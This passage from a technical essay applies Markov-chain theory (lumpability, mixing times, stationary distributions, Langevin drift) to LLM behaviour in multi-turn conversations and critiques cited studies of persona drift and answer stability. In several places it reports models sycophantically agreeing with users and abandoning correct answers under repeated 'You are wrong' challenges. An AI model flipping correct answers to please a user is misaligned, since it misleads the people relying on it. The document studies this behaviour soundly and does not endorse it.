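The equivalence rules out any influence from text outside the window. It implies little else, because any process becomes Markov if its state includes its whole history. *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012) notes the same problem in sociophysics, where simulated societies are formally Markov chains but there is "not too much to learn from this fact alone", because the state is the configuration of every agent.

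The result for tokens also holds for turns if whatever writes the other messages depends only on the text in the state. Self-play between two fixed models meets this condition, and so does compaction if the summary depends only on the current context. The state includes any hidden reasoning that the model rereads. Web searches whose results change from day to day, or memories from other conversations, make the next state depend on something outside the context window. If the provider replaces the model midway through the conversation, the chain is no longer time-homogeneous.

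### Why coarse-graining usually destroys the property

To get a usable matrix, researchers have to group the astronomically many contexts under a few labels. *Software in the natural world* (2024), which studies how a system's large-scale behaviour can become independent of its details, observes that most such groupings break the Markov property. The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact condition for keeping it, which *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) calls strong lumpability. Let the sets A₁, …, Aᵣ divide up the full states, and let P(Aⱼ | x) be the probability of moving from the full state x to anywhere in Aⱼ. The condition is that, for every pair of sets,

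P(Aⱼ | x) is the same for all x in Aᵢ.

If the condition holds, the labels form a Markov chain for every starting distribution, and the shared values are the entries of its transition matrix. Otherwise, the labels are not Markov for at least some starting distributions.

*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates the condition with Kemeny and Snell's weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is rainy, snowy or nice. A nice day follows either rain or snow with probability ¼, so the two can share the label "bad weather". Rain and nice weather can't share a label, because snow follows rain with probability ¼ but follows nice weather with probability ½.

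For a persona label, the condition requires the model to be equally likely to lose the persona at the next turn in every context that counts as "in persona". This is unlikely to hold, because these contexts might be 200 or 200,000 tokens long, and they include some where the persona has already slipped and recovered and others where the user is about to challenge it.

Researchers can relax the requirement by letting the next label depend on the last k labels. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) calls exact cases of this rare as well. With m labels, researchers must also estimate mᵏ(m − 1) probabilities, a number that grows quickly with k. Five topics and a memory of three turns require 500.

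### Stable and unstable conversations in one pool

A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that half of all conversations are stable and lose their persona with probability 0.02 per turn, while the other half are unstable and lose it with probability 0.40. A lost persona never returns. At the first turn, the average probability of loss is 0.21. A researcher who puts this average into a single chain predicts that 0.79¹⁰, or 9.5%, of conversations still have the persona after ten turns. The true share is

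½(0.98¹⁰) + ½(0.60¹⁰) ≈ 0.41.

The prediction is too low because unstable conversations drop out early, leaving mostly stable ones. Among the remaining conversations, the probability of loss falls from 0.21 at the first turn to 0.16 at the second and 0.02 at the eleventh. Each conversation's rate of loss stays constant in this example, but a researcher might conclude from the decline that personas become more stable over time.

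Using more of the data reduces the error but does not remove it. If the researcher pools every transition from the first ten turns, the estimated rate is about 0.10 and the prediction for turn ten improves to 34%. But the same chain predicts 12% for turn 20, where the true share is 33%.

Strictly, this example violates time-homogeneity but not the Markov property. A lost persona never returns, so a persona that is intact now has always been intact, and the history adds no information beyond the current label and the turn number. The Markov property fails if personas can recover. Suppose a lost persona returns with probability 0.5 per turn, and two conversations are both in persona after turn 2. If one of them lapsed at turn 1, it probably belongs to the unstable half, and it lapses again at turn 3 with probability 0.38. The probability is 0.12 for a conversation that never lapsed.

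Adding the type of conversation to the state would make the process Markov again, but the type is hidden. Physicists sometimes deal with hidden variables by lengthening the time step instead. *A Finite-Lag Markov Chain Model for Coarse-Graining Linear SDEs* (Chen, 2026) analyses how the errors of a Markov approximation depend on the length of this step in a class of linear random systems. Observing only every tenth turn of a conversation might help if the hidden variable is a passing mood, but it can't help if the variable lasts for the whole conversation, as the type does here.

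### Testing for the Markov property

The simplest test compares the observed two-turn transition probabilities with the square of the one-turn transition matrix. The two are equal for a time-homogeneous Markov chain, by the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. In the example without recovery, squaring the one-turn probability of keeping the persona gives 0.79² = 0.624, but the true two-turn probability is 0.660. Even if the one-turn rate is known exactly, this gap reaches twice the standard error only after about 700 conversations. Over ten turns the gap is wide enough to detect with ten conversations, so the test is much more sensitive over long intervals.

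Some processes pass this test without being Markov. For example, replies could come in groups of three, where separate coin flips decide whether the first two are formal, and the third is formal exactly when the first two match. Any two replies are independent, so the equation holds, but the first two together determine the third.

Another test is whether earlier turns improve the prediction. A researcher fits one chain that uses the last label and another that uses the last two, then compares the probabilities they give to held-out conversations. Held-out conversations are needed because the two-label chain always fits the training data at least as well as the one-label chain. If the two-label chain also predicts the held-out conversations better, the last label is incomplete, but the test doesn't identify the cause. It could be the model's memory of earlier turns, a mixture of conversation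 types, or labelling mistakes. If a judge sometimes mislabels a reply, older labels help to show whether the latest one is right.

Forking is the most direct test of the Markov property. The researcher finds two contexts with the same label but different histories, adds the same user message to both and samples many replies from each. If the property holds, the next labels have the same distribution in both cases. With 500 replies from each context, a label that appears in 10% of one set and 15% of the other differs by about 2.4 standard errors. One clear difference is enough to show that the labels don't form a Markov chain, but agreement supports the property only for the histories tested. It therefore helps to choose pairs that are likely to differ, such as a short context and a nearly full one. Ding and colleagues' comparison of real and shuffled coding sessions was close to such a test,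 and its result suggests that a state for that measure doesn't need to include the order of events.

### How much history matters

Task performance shows that the latest message is not a sufficient state. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models the same instructions either in one message or in pieces over several turns. Average performance was about 90% with one message and 65% with several. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions lost little information.

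In a follow-up on four of the tasks, models received the pieces one at a time, then all together in a final message. GPT-4o scored 76.6 in this condition and 90.9 when it received the same list without the earlier turns. The last message gave the same information both times, so the difference came from the earlier turns. Laban and Hayashi found that models tend to propose a full solution too early and then rely on it too heavily.

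More recent models show the same problem. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that spreading out the instructions lowered scores by 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1 for GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o. They then replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", replayed the user's recorded messages and had the model generate its later replies again. Of 237 conversations that had gone badly, 63.7% improved after at least one such edit, although edits at 57.6% of the positions tried made no difference to the score. An edit's effect was almost uncorrelated with its distance from the end of the conversation (−0.005), which counts against using only the last few turns as the state.

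The 63.7% figure is probably too high. The researchers chose conversations with poor scores and tried about six edits on each, so random variation between reruns would look like improvement. When they repeated 60 of the strongest edits, 17 gave different kinds of results across runs, even at temperature zero. Chance improvements would also be spread evenly across positions, which could hide some effect of distance.

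*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) fitted two-state chains to models' behaviour, instead of their task scores, over 20-turn conversations. A program labelled each reply by whether it showed one behaviour, such as refusing a request, giving a false answer or sycophantically agreeing with the user. The sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, called the trace of the matrix, would be 1 if each reply were independent of the last. It averaged 1.31 across three open models and six datasets, and was highest for refusals, at nearly 1.6.

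Simhi and colleagues equate a trace of 1 with the Markov property, but a trace of 1 indicates independence between turns, which is a much stronger condition. A chain with a trace of 1.31 can satisfy the Markov property exactly. Their test of longer memory is more relevant. They compared the probability of a behaviour after k consecutive occurrences with its probability after k − 1 occurrences that followed a turn without it. The difference was largest for k = 1 but still positive for k = 2 and 3, so the history contained predictive information beyond the last label.

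The order of the questions may explain much of this persistence. Simhi and colleagues arranged them so that each resembled the one before, so a run of refusals may simply reflect a run of dangerous requests. When they shuffled the questions, the average trace fell to 1.06. They take this as a sign that history has less influence when the topic keeps changing, but the trace would also fall if similar questions had caused the persistence. In a better-controlled comparison of how Llama 3.1 answered the same question after different earlier behaviour, the traces were only 1.03 to 1.20. Earlier behaviour still seems to matter, but much less than the first figure suggests. The labelling program also made errors in about 6.5% of cases, which could by itself create some apparent dependence on older turns.

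*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that replies in real conversations may depend on a shorter stretch of the history than researchers often assume. Models with a reduced context often did about as well as models with the full history, and many follow-up messages contained enough instruction to be answered without the earlier turns. However, the study used a judge model to compare the quality of replies. Two replies can be equally good and still differ in tone or character, so this result doesn't show that a persona score has the Markov property.

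### A transition model in embedding space

An embedding, which is a long list of numbers, can retain far more of a conversation than a label can. *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses an embedding of the whole conversation so far as the state. Its system, SCOPE, helps a chatbot choose among candidate replies by simulating where each might lead. SCOPE treats the conversation as a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with a choice at each step. The chatbot chooses a reply, and the user's unpredictable answer moves the conversation to its next state.

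The embedding has 4,096 numbers and comes from Llama Guard 2, a model that detects harmful content. Chen and colleagues trained one set of networks to predict how the chatbot's reply changes the embedding and another to predict how the user's answer changes it. The training data came from a large public collection of chats. Because the simulation generates no text, it ran about 92 times faster than one that used a language model.

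The researchers compared the direction and length of each predicted step with those of the real one. The average prediction of several networks had roughly the right direction but was too short, as one would expect from averaging many possible outcomes. Networks that predicted a whole distribution gave steps of about the right length, but their directions were more scattered. Both kinds predicted the chatbot's replies better than the user's. These comparisons don't test the Markov property, which would require checking whether earlier embeddings improve the prediction.

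SCOPE nevertheless outperformed competing methods at choosing replies that led to longer answers from a simulated user and to less harmful conversations. This result is weaker evidence for the transition model than it seems, because the planner only has to rank five candidate replies correctly. Chen and colleagues note that more accurate transitions do not necessarily improve planning.

The paper also proves that planning with embeddings gives the same choices as planning with text if every conversation has its own distinct embedding and the transition probabilities and rewards carry over exactly. It acknowledges that this may be impossible in practice. The assumption also removes the coarse-graining, because an embedding that keeps all conversations distinct has as many states as the text. If different conversations share an embedding, the lumpability condition applies again.

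### Systems that are Markov by design

Designers can guarantee the Markov property by restricting a model's input. If an agent receives only a fixed instruction and its own last output, that output is the whole state. De Marzo and colleagues applied this principle to agents that received only the current list of labels, and physicists have used it with a word-generation agent to look for detailed balance. An agent that receives a fixed-length summary and rewrites it at every turn is also Markov, with the summary as its state. If a program keeps only the last five messages, those messages are its state.

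The guarantee applies to the text, not to a score computed from it. Two outputs with the same persona score can differ in wording and lead to different replies, so the score still has to pass the tests. Symmetry can sometimes show that a quantity is a valid state without those tests. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the difference between the numbers of agents with each label is a valid state if it doesn't matter which agents hold which label or in what order they are listed. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* shows more generally that a chain's symmetries guarantee that certain groupings of its states are lumpable.

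Some language models have a fixed-size state inside them. In Sagawa (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, the internal state of recurrent networks and state-space models follows the rule

hₜ = φ(hₜ₋₁, yₜ),

where yₜ is the latest token and φ is a fixed function. The pair (hₜ, yₜ) is then a Markov chain, although the tokens alone generally aren't. Transformers, the design behind most current models, work from the entire sequence. They store intermediate results that they can update token by token, but this store grows with the text. Sagawa therefore calls the output of transformers "genuinely non-Markovian", which may seem to contradict Zekri and colleagues. In fact they are describing different states. The sequence of single tokens isn't Markov, and the sequence of whole windows is.

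### Where the user belongs

Most conversations involve a human user, whom a Markov description can treat either as part of the state or as an outside input. If the user is part of the state, the state includes what they want, know and feel, as well as the text. This description is more complete, but researchers can't observe most of the user's mental state or restore it for a rerun.

The hidden part of the state may matter a great deal. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the losses in Laban and Hayashi's experiments come from a gap between what users intend and what models understand, not from a lack of ability. If they are right, users who type the same words can have different intentions and so be in different states. A chain based on the text alone would pool these users, which is the same kind of error as pooling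 stable and unstable conversations.

If the user is treated as an outside input, each message u has its own transition matrix P(u), and the matrix for three turns is the product P(u₁)P(u₂)P(u₃). Powers of a single matrix describe several turns only if every message has the same effect or the messages are drawn at random from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the model's replies. A benchmark that draws its questions at random meets the second condition, but a person usually responds to what the model has just written.

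Li and colleagues kept the user's messages unchanged in their replays, so they also left out any effect an edited reply would have had on what the user wrote next. If a persona drifts because the user and the model reinforce each other's behavior, an experiment with scripted messages will miss part of the cause.

A simulated user restores the feedback and allows exact reruns, since the text can again serve as the whole state. But Laban and Hayashi say that their simulated conversations are not representative of those between people and models. The transition probabilities from such an experiment describe a particular pair of programs, and replacing the simulated user could change those probabilities as much as replacing the model under test.

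## Stationary distributions and mixing times

The stationary distribution of a Markov chain describes where the chain ends up in the long run, and the mixing time is how long it takes to get there. Both are properties of the transition matrix, so researchers can compute them for any fitted chain, including one that describes real conversations badly.

### When a chain settles

Let π be a list of probabilities, one for each state. It is a stationary distribution of the transition matrix P if

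πP = π.

A large set of conversations that has the stationary distribution at one turn also has it at the next. Individual conversations keep changing state, but on average as many enter each state as leave it.

Every time-homogeneous Markov chain with finitely many states has at least one stationary distribution. It has only one if it has a single recurrent class, meaning a set of states that can all reach one another and that the chain can't leave. If a persona eventually becomes either permanent or lost for good, each outcome is a separate recurrent class, and the long-run split between them depends on how the conversations began.

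Convergence also requires the recurrent class to be aperiodic, which rules out chains that visit their states in a fixed rotation. A model that alternates forever between two wordings uses each half the time, so (½, ½) is its only stationary distribution. But if the first wording is known, every later one is too, so the distribution at each turn never converges to (½, ½).

Total variation distance measures how far a chain still has to go. For two distributions p and q, it is

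d(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

which is also the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no state in common. The mixing time t(δ) is the smallest number of steps after which the distance from π is at most δ, whatever the starting state. Mathematicians often set δ to ¼, but a claim that the opening of a conversation no longer matters needs a stricter value, such as 0.01.

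### Right and wrong answers

Suppose that a user asks a model the same question at every turn. A correct answer turns wrong with probability a = 0.05 per turn, and a wrong one turns right with probability b = 0.15. If pₙ is the probability of a correct answer after n turns, then

pₙ₊₁ = (1 − a)pₙ + b(1 − pₙ) = b + (1 − a − b)pₙ.

Setting pₙ₊₁ equal to pₙ gives a long-run accuracy of b/(a + b) = 0.15/0.20 = 75%. The gap between the current and the long-run accuracy shrinks by a factor of 1 − a − b = 0.8 at each turn, so

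pₙ = 0.75 + (p₀ − 0.75) × 0.8ⁿ.

A model that starts fully correct has an accuracy of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8⁹, or about 78%, after nine turns. With only two states, the total variation distance is |pₙ − 0.75|. In the worst case, where the model starts with a wrong answer, this distance shrinks to ¼ within 5 turns and to 0.01 within 20.

The long-run accuracy depends on the ratio of a to b, and how quickly the chain converges to it depends on their sum. If a and b were both a tenth as large, the long-run accuracy would still be 75%, but a model that started fully correct would be at 96% after nine turns. The mixing time for δ = 0.01 would be 214 turns, so a long-run figure is of little use without the time needed to reach it.

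### Repeated "Think again" prompts

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) fitted chains like this to models that faced the same challenge repeatedly. It tested mainly Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano, both now old, on multiple-choice questions at temperature 0. After the first answer, the model received "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns, without any new information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems.

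| Model | Challenge | First turn | Lowest later turn | Fitted long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Think again | 40.7 | 30.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Are you sure? | 41.4 | 36.4 | 25.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | You are wrong | 41.0 | 29.1 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Think again | 30.3 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Are you sure? | 31.6 | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | You are wrong | 31.5 | 19.1 | 21.8 |

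As a control, the researchers repeated the question to Gemini without any challenge. Accuracy then varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points, so the challenges probably caused most of the decline.

He et al. estimated the transition probabilities from 80% of the questions, then simulated accuracy on the other 20%, starting from the real first-turn accuracy. For "Think again", the simulated accuracy at the tenth turn was off by 0.38 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 points for Gemini. This shows that the probabilities carry over reasonably well to new questions. He et al. held out no turns, so whether the probabilities also carry over to later turns remains untested. A stronger test would estimate them from the first five turns and predict the last five.

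In four of the six rows, accuracy dipped slightly below the fitted long-run value within ten turns, so the chain adds little to the observed curve. For Gemini with the "Are you sure?" follow-up, the long-run value is 25.8%, more than 10 percentage points below the lowest observed accuracy. If that lowest accuracy came at the last turn, the gap was closing by only about 4% per turn, and accuracy would take more than 60 follow-ups to come within a point of the long-run value. Nobody has checked whether the transition probabilities would stay the same for that long.

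The long-run value is also a poor guide to how the model will do on any single question. At temperature 0 a model's answers are nearly deterministic, so the randomness in the chain comes mostly from differences between questions. The model may keep answering some questions correctly indefinitely and may never recover on others.

Guessing may explain part of the decline. MathQA questions have five options, so a model that switched between them at random would end at 20% accuracy, close to GPT-4.1-nano's long-run accuracy under the "You are wrong" prompt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, the same model started at about 10% and rose by roughly 2 points. He and colleagues suggest that it was switching at random from wrong guesses to right ones.

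A smaller experiment added a reworded version of the question to each challenge. The fitted long-run losses were 12.7 to 34.8 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku on MathQA, but only 2.5 to 6.3 points for GPT-4o on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### Agreement that follows from counting

*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two-state chain to models that revise their own solutions. Each attempt receives only the question and the previous answer. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the predicted long-run accuracy was off by an average of 2.88 points across five mathematics benchmarks, and by at most 0.1 points on three of them. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes accuracy with a recursion of the same form as the one for pₙ₊₁ above.

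Agreement this close can be an accounting identity. Suppose that a set of runs contains C correct and W wrong answers, with F changes from right to wrong and the same number from wrong to right. The estimates are then a = F/C and b = F/W, so

b/(a + b) = C/(C + W),

which is just the average accuracy of those runs. The calculation makes no use of the Markov property. Once accuracy has levelled off, the changes in the two directions nearly balance. A researcher who estimates a and b from such runs will therefore find that the chain "predicts" their plateau, even if the process isn't Markov.

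Wang and colleagues define their baseline long-run accuracy by the changes observed when a model revises its answers on the same benchmark, so some of the agreement may be due to the identity. A real test would use the probabilities from early rounds to predict a plateau that the runs had not yet reached.

### Why fitted mixing times can be too short

The second eigenvalue of a two-state matrix, 1 − a − b, sets the speed of mixing. Simhi and colleagues calculated it by subtracting 1 from the trace. Their average trace of 1.31 gives an eigenvalue of 0.31, so the influence of the first state falls below 1% in four turns. For refusals, where the trace was nearly 1.6, this takes about nine turns. Newer models had similar traces on one of the sycophancy tests, 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.23 for GPT-5.

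These times are correct only if the labels have the Markov property, and Simhi and colleagues themselves found that the labels depend on more than the previous turn. Pooling different types of conversation also distorts mixing times, as it distorted the persona forecast in the earlier example. Suppose that each reply is formal with probability 0.9 in half of all conversations and 0.5 in the other half, regardless of the earlier replies in the same conversation.

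The reply at turn 100 is formal with probability 0.76 if the first reply was formal and 0.57 if it was casual. This difference never shrinks, because the first reply is lasting evidence of the type of conversation. A chain fitted to the whole collection has a second eigenvalue of 0.19, which wrongly suggests that the opening stops predicting later replies within three turns.

### The theorem for whole context windows

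Zekri and colleagues avoid this problem by taking all the text in the context window as the state. They proved that the resulting chain has a unique stationary distribution. Text only gets longer until the window is full, so the chain never returns to a partly filled window. The full windows form a single recurrent class, because softmax gives every token some probability and K new tokens are enough to replace all the text in a window of K tokens. If Q is the transition matrix, then after n tokens, with n at least K,

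|(Qⁿ)ᵢⱼ − πⱼ| ≤ (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1).

Here ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows of text the model has generated, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. Every K steps, two runs with different histories have at least a small chance of arriving at the same text, so the chance that they have done so at least once grows with each window.

For a real model, ε is extremely small. With T tokens in the vocabulary, there are Tᴷ full windows, and their probabilities sum to one, so the smallest can't exceed 1/Tᴷ. For GPT-2 this limit is about 10^−4,814, so the bound falls below ¼ only after roughly 10^4,814 windows of text.

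The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the true mixing time may be far shorter. But it can't be shorter than the time needed to fill the window, because partly filled windows have zero probability under the stationary distribution. A dialogue of 50 turns at 500 tokens each takes up 25,000 tokens, or 2.5% of a million-token window. Throughout that dialogue, the total variation distance from the stationary distribution is 1, the largest possible value.

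A summary measure such as a persona score could settle sooner than the text, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem also describes a model that generates text without new input until its original prompt has dropped out of the context window, whereas chat software usually keeps the system prompt and users keep adding messages. Nucleus sampling also undermines the proof because it gives many tokens zero probability.

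Temperature has a large effect on mixing time, even in tiny models. Zekri and colleagues' toy model took about 30 steps to reach its stationary distribution at temperature 2 and 300 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached that distribution after a million steps.

### What keeps a conversation from settling

A stationary distribution belongs to one fixed transition matrix, but a growing context can change the matrix at every turn. In the two-state example, if the chance of a correct answer turning wrong rose gradually from 0.05 to 0.15 while the chance of recovery stayed at 0.15, the long-run accuracy would fall from 75% to 50%. Actual accuracy would follow with a delay.

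A user who changes the subject can abruptly change the stationary distribution a conversation is approaching. Questions about code and questions about a divorce may have different transition matrices, each with its own stationary distribution. If mixing takes 20 turns and the user switches between these subjects every five, the conversation never settles into either distribution.

Compaction, in which the software summarises earlier text, also changes the transition matrix. If it happens repeatedly, behaviour may depend on how recently it last happened. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, however, compaction barely affected the assistant's manner.

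Many conversations end before they can mix, and those that last are a biased sample. Suppose that the model gives a wrong answer after a correct one with probability a = 0.05 and a correct answer after a wrong one with probability b = 0.15. Its long-run accuracy is then 75%. If users leave with probability 0.2 after each wrong answer and never after a correct one, accuracy among the remaining conversations levels off at about 85%. This higher figure depends on when users leave as well as on how the model behaves.

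### Flat averages and better tests

A flat average over turns may suggest that conversations have settled, but an average can stay level while the distribution around it changes. Suppose that a model imitates its own earlier replies. After n replies, of which k were formal, the next is formal with probability

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

This probability is 0.5 at the start of every conversation. After 98 replies it is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 or any other value up to 0.99, and each conversation then stays close to its own value. The average over all conversations is still 0.5 at every turn. In this process, called Pólya's urn, early replies influence all later ones.

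An average can also be flat because nothing has had time to change, or because it started at its long-run value. In the two-state example, if three quarters of the conversations start with a correct answer, accuracy is 75% from the beginning, but the effect of each conversation's first answer still takes 20 turns to fade.

A better test is to run many conversations from a very warm opening and many from a very cold one, then check whether the two sets of scores eventually match. Yang's groups of Qwen agents passed this test, but the groups of DeepSeek agents failed.

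Forking can test the Markov property over a single turn, and with longer runs it can also measure mixing. A researcher starts runs from two different contexts at turn 50, with the same simulated user, and counts the turns until their scores match. If the scores never match, the state at turn 50 still affects them.

These tests should compare whole distributions, because two sets of scores can have the same mean and different spreads. Even samples from identical distributions will differ by chance. With five equally likely categories, the measured total variation distance averages about 0.11 with 100 runs from each start and about 0.04 with 1,000. Researchers can estimate how large a distance chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the runs between the two sets and recalculating the distance. A match shows that the measured score no longer depends on the start, though the texts behind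 it may still differ.

### Chains that keep only the last output

Some systems have a fixed transition matrix. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a sentence repeatedly. Each input contained only the same instruction and the latest version of the sentence, so the chain was Markov by design. When the models always took the most probable token, most chains soon stopped changing or fell into a short cycle. In a longer test with random sampling, they ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 steps from each of 450 sentences.

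Even these chains had not become stationary. Between 66% and 76% of them, depending on the source of the sentences, were still producing new sentences in the last 50 steps. Geng and colleagues fitted a matrix to the first half of each chain, with all the rarer sentences merged into one state, and compared its stationary distribution with the second half. The median total variation distance was 0.31 to 0.41. Reusing the frequencies from the first half gave a better match, with distances of 0.25 to 0.33.

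The fitted matrix was unlikely to do better in this comparison. The identity for right and wrong answers also holds for more than two states, so a matrix fitted to the transitions along a single path has a stationary distribution that almost exactly matches the state frequencies on that path. Smoothing the counts probably made the match worse.

The fitted matrices also had second eigenvalues of about 0.6 to 0.7, which would mean that the starting point has almost no effect after about 9 to 13 steps. This conflicts with the fact that new sentences kept appearing at a steady rate over 500 steps. Merging the rare sentences into one state probably hid the slow part of the drift.

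The matrices were more useful for predicting when a sentence would return. In a stationary chain, the average gap between visits to state i is 1/πᵢ. On a logarithmic scale, these predicted gaps correlated with the observed gaps in the second half at 0.53 to 0.73. This is modest support for the fitted chain, because frequent sentences return sooner in almost any process.

### Iterated learning

In iterated learning, each learner sees data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis and produces data for the next. If the learners are Bayesian, a theorem identifies the chain's stationary distribution without any fitting. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) credits Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish with proving in 2007 that such a chain converges to the learners' prior, the probability p(h) that a learner gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any data.

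Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, explain the theorem by treating the chain as a standard sampling method. A learner who sees data d chooses hypothesis h′ with probability p(h′|d), which is proportional to p(d|h′)p(h′) by Bayes' rule. If the previous learner's hypothesis came from the prior, the next learner chooses h′ with probability

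Σ_d p(h′|d) Σ_h p(d|h)p(h) = Σ_d p(h′|d)p(d) = p(h′).

The prior is a stationary distribution of the chain, and the chain converges to it if the chain has a single recurrent class and is aperiodic. The proof assumes that all learners share a prior and a correct account of how hypotheses produce data, and that they choose hypotheses at random in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

Convergence can be quick. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites an experiment in which people converged on positive linear functions within one to four generations, whatever data the chain started from. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a simple model of language evolution with n hypotheses, in which learners stop learning anything new after on the order of log n × log log n rounds.

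Zhu and Griffiths used the method to estimate GPT-4's priors. In one task, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and that prediction and used it in the next prompt. For each task they ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1, from varied starting points.

In a task about the strength of causes, a statistical test suggested that the chains had converged by round 7 or 8. The researchers also used the estimated priors to predict new judgments by GPT-4. The correlations were 0.86 for causes that produce an effect and 0.79 for causes that prevent it, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for a uniform prior. Typical errors were smaller with the estimated prior for causes that produce an effect, but very slightly smaller with the uniform prior for causes that prevent it. The chains had recovered some real information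 about GPT-4, but it improved the predictions only a little.

A coin-flipping task shows how hard convergence is to judge. Zhu and Griffiths list the task as converging after one round, but they also describe a distribution that gradually became U-shaped, with most estimates close to 0 or 1. The Mann–Whitney test, which they used in the causal task, compares ranks and can miss a distribution spreading out evenly from its centre.

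*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines whether language models choose answers randomly or deterministically. A model that always gives the most probable answer doesn't sample from its beliefs, so a chain of its answers need not converge to its prior.

Each learner in the theorem sees only the latest data, whereas an ordinary conversation keeps the earlier messages, so the theorem does not imply that a model in self-play returns to its default character. The probability for the imitating model described earlier, (k + 1)/(n + 2), is exactly the prediction of a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior who remembers every reply. That learner becomes more and more committed to whatever the early replies suggested and never returns to its prior.

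### Resampling words in a masked model

Researchers have also run such chains on masked language models, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) drew on iterated learning to study one of these models, BERT. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (Sana, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) analysed how fast a chain of this type mixes. The chain starts with a passage of text, then repeatedly hides a random token and replaces it with a draw from the model's probabilities. This procedure is Glauber dynamics, which physicists introduced to study the Ising model by updating one spin at a time.

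The chain converges to a unique stationary distribution because every token has a positive probability, so the chain can reach any text of length n and can also leave a token unchanged. This distribution differs from any that the model directly predicts for a single word.

Sana and colleagues showed that the predictions of five masked models do not come from a single distribution over texts. They changed two words of a passage in either order and added up the log-probability ratios along the way. A single distribution would give the same total for both orders, but the totals differed by 0.64 to 0.80 on average, so the implied odds typically differed by a factor of about two.

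They also proved that the chain mixes quickly when tokens influence one another only weakly:

t(δ) ≤ [n/(1 − α)] × [ln n + ln(1/δ)].

Here α, which must be below 1, is the largest combined influence that the other tokens can have on the prediction at one position. In BERT, the estimated α did not fall below 1 until the temperature was between 10 and 11, far above the range in which BERT produces coherent text. Another theorem gives a minimum mixing time for chains that get stuck at low temperatures. For one trap in BERT, this minimum was about 0.014 steps, but the chain stayed there for 4,950 steps. Both theorems are correct, but their bounds, like the one for context windows, are too loose to give a time scale for a real model.

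Simulations started pairs of chains from unrelated passages and updated the same position in both, with the random draws arranged to agree as often as possible. Identical texts stay identical, so the share of pairs that don't yet match gives an upper limit on the distance between the two chains' distributions. With the model RoBERTa, pairs typically matched within 10,000 steps only above a temperature of about 1.5 to 2. Mixing is probably slow at lower temperatures, although a different way of pairing the draws might have made the texts match sooner.

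Distance from the starting text can make mixing look faster than it is. Sana and colleagues measured how far BERT's texts had moved from their starts after 10,000 steps at temperature 1, and described the results as consistent with fast mixing. At the same temperature, however, they found 17 traps in 30 runs, lasting 671 steps on average. Two runs can both move far from their openings and get stuck in different places. Persona drift scores that record only distance from a baseline have the same weakness.

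## Drift, diffusion and restoring forces

Markov chains suit labels such as "formal" and "casual". For a score that varies continuously, physicists usually split each change into an average part and a random part. The average part may pull the score back towards some level, as a spring pulls a weight. Such a restoring force would limit drift however long a conversation lasts. Several researchers believe they have found one in conversations, but most of the published evidence would look much the same if there were no force, or if the force came from the user.

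### The Langevin equation and its discrete form

Let x be a drift score at time t. The Langevin equation, named after a physicist who studied particles jostled by molecules, is

dx = μ(x) dt + σ(x) dW.

The drift term μ(x) is the average change per unit of time at the value x. The function σ(x) sets the strength of the noise, and dW is a small random number with mean zero and variance dt, independent of all earlier ones. The drift term doesn't measure how far a persona drifts. Random changes can add up to a large drift even when the term is zero, and a strong drift term can hold a persona in place.

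With one turn as the time step, the equation becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + μ(xₜ) + σ(xₜ)ηₜ,

where ηₜ is a standard normal random number. This describes a conversation only if the score has the Markov property, the two functions stay the same from turn to turn, and the noise in different turns is independent. The continuous version also requires small steps, which rules out jumps like Claude Sonnet 4.5's at the first step of Ding and colleagues' coding session. Turns are discrete anyway, so the discrete form is usually the safer choice.

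The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is the special case with constant noise and a pull proportional to the distance from some level m:

dx = −θ(x − m) dt + σ dW.

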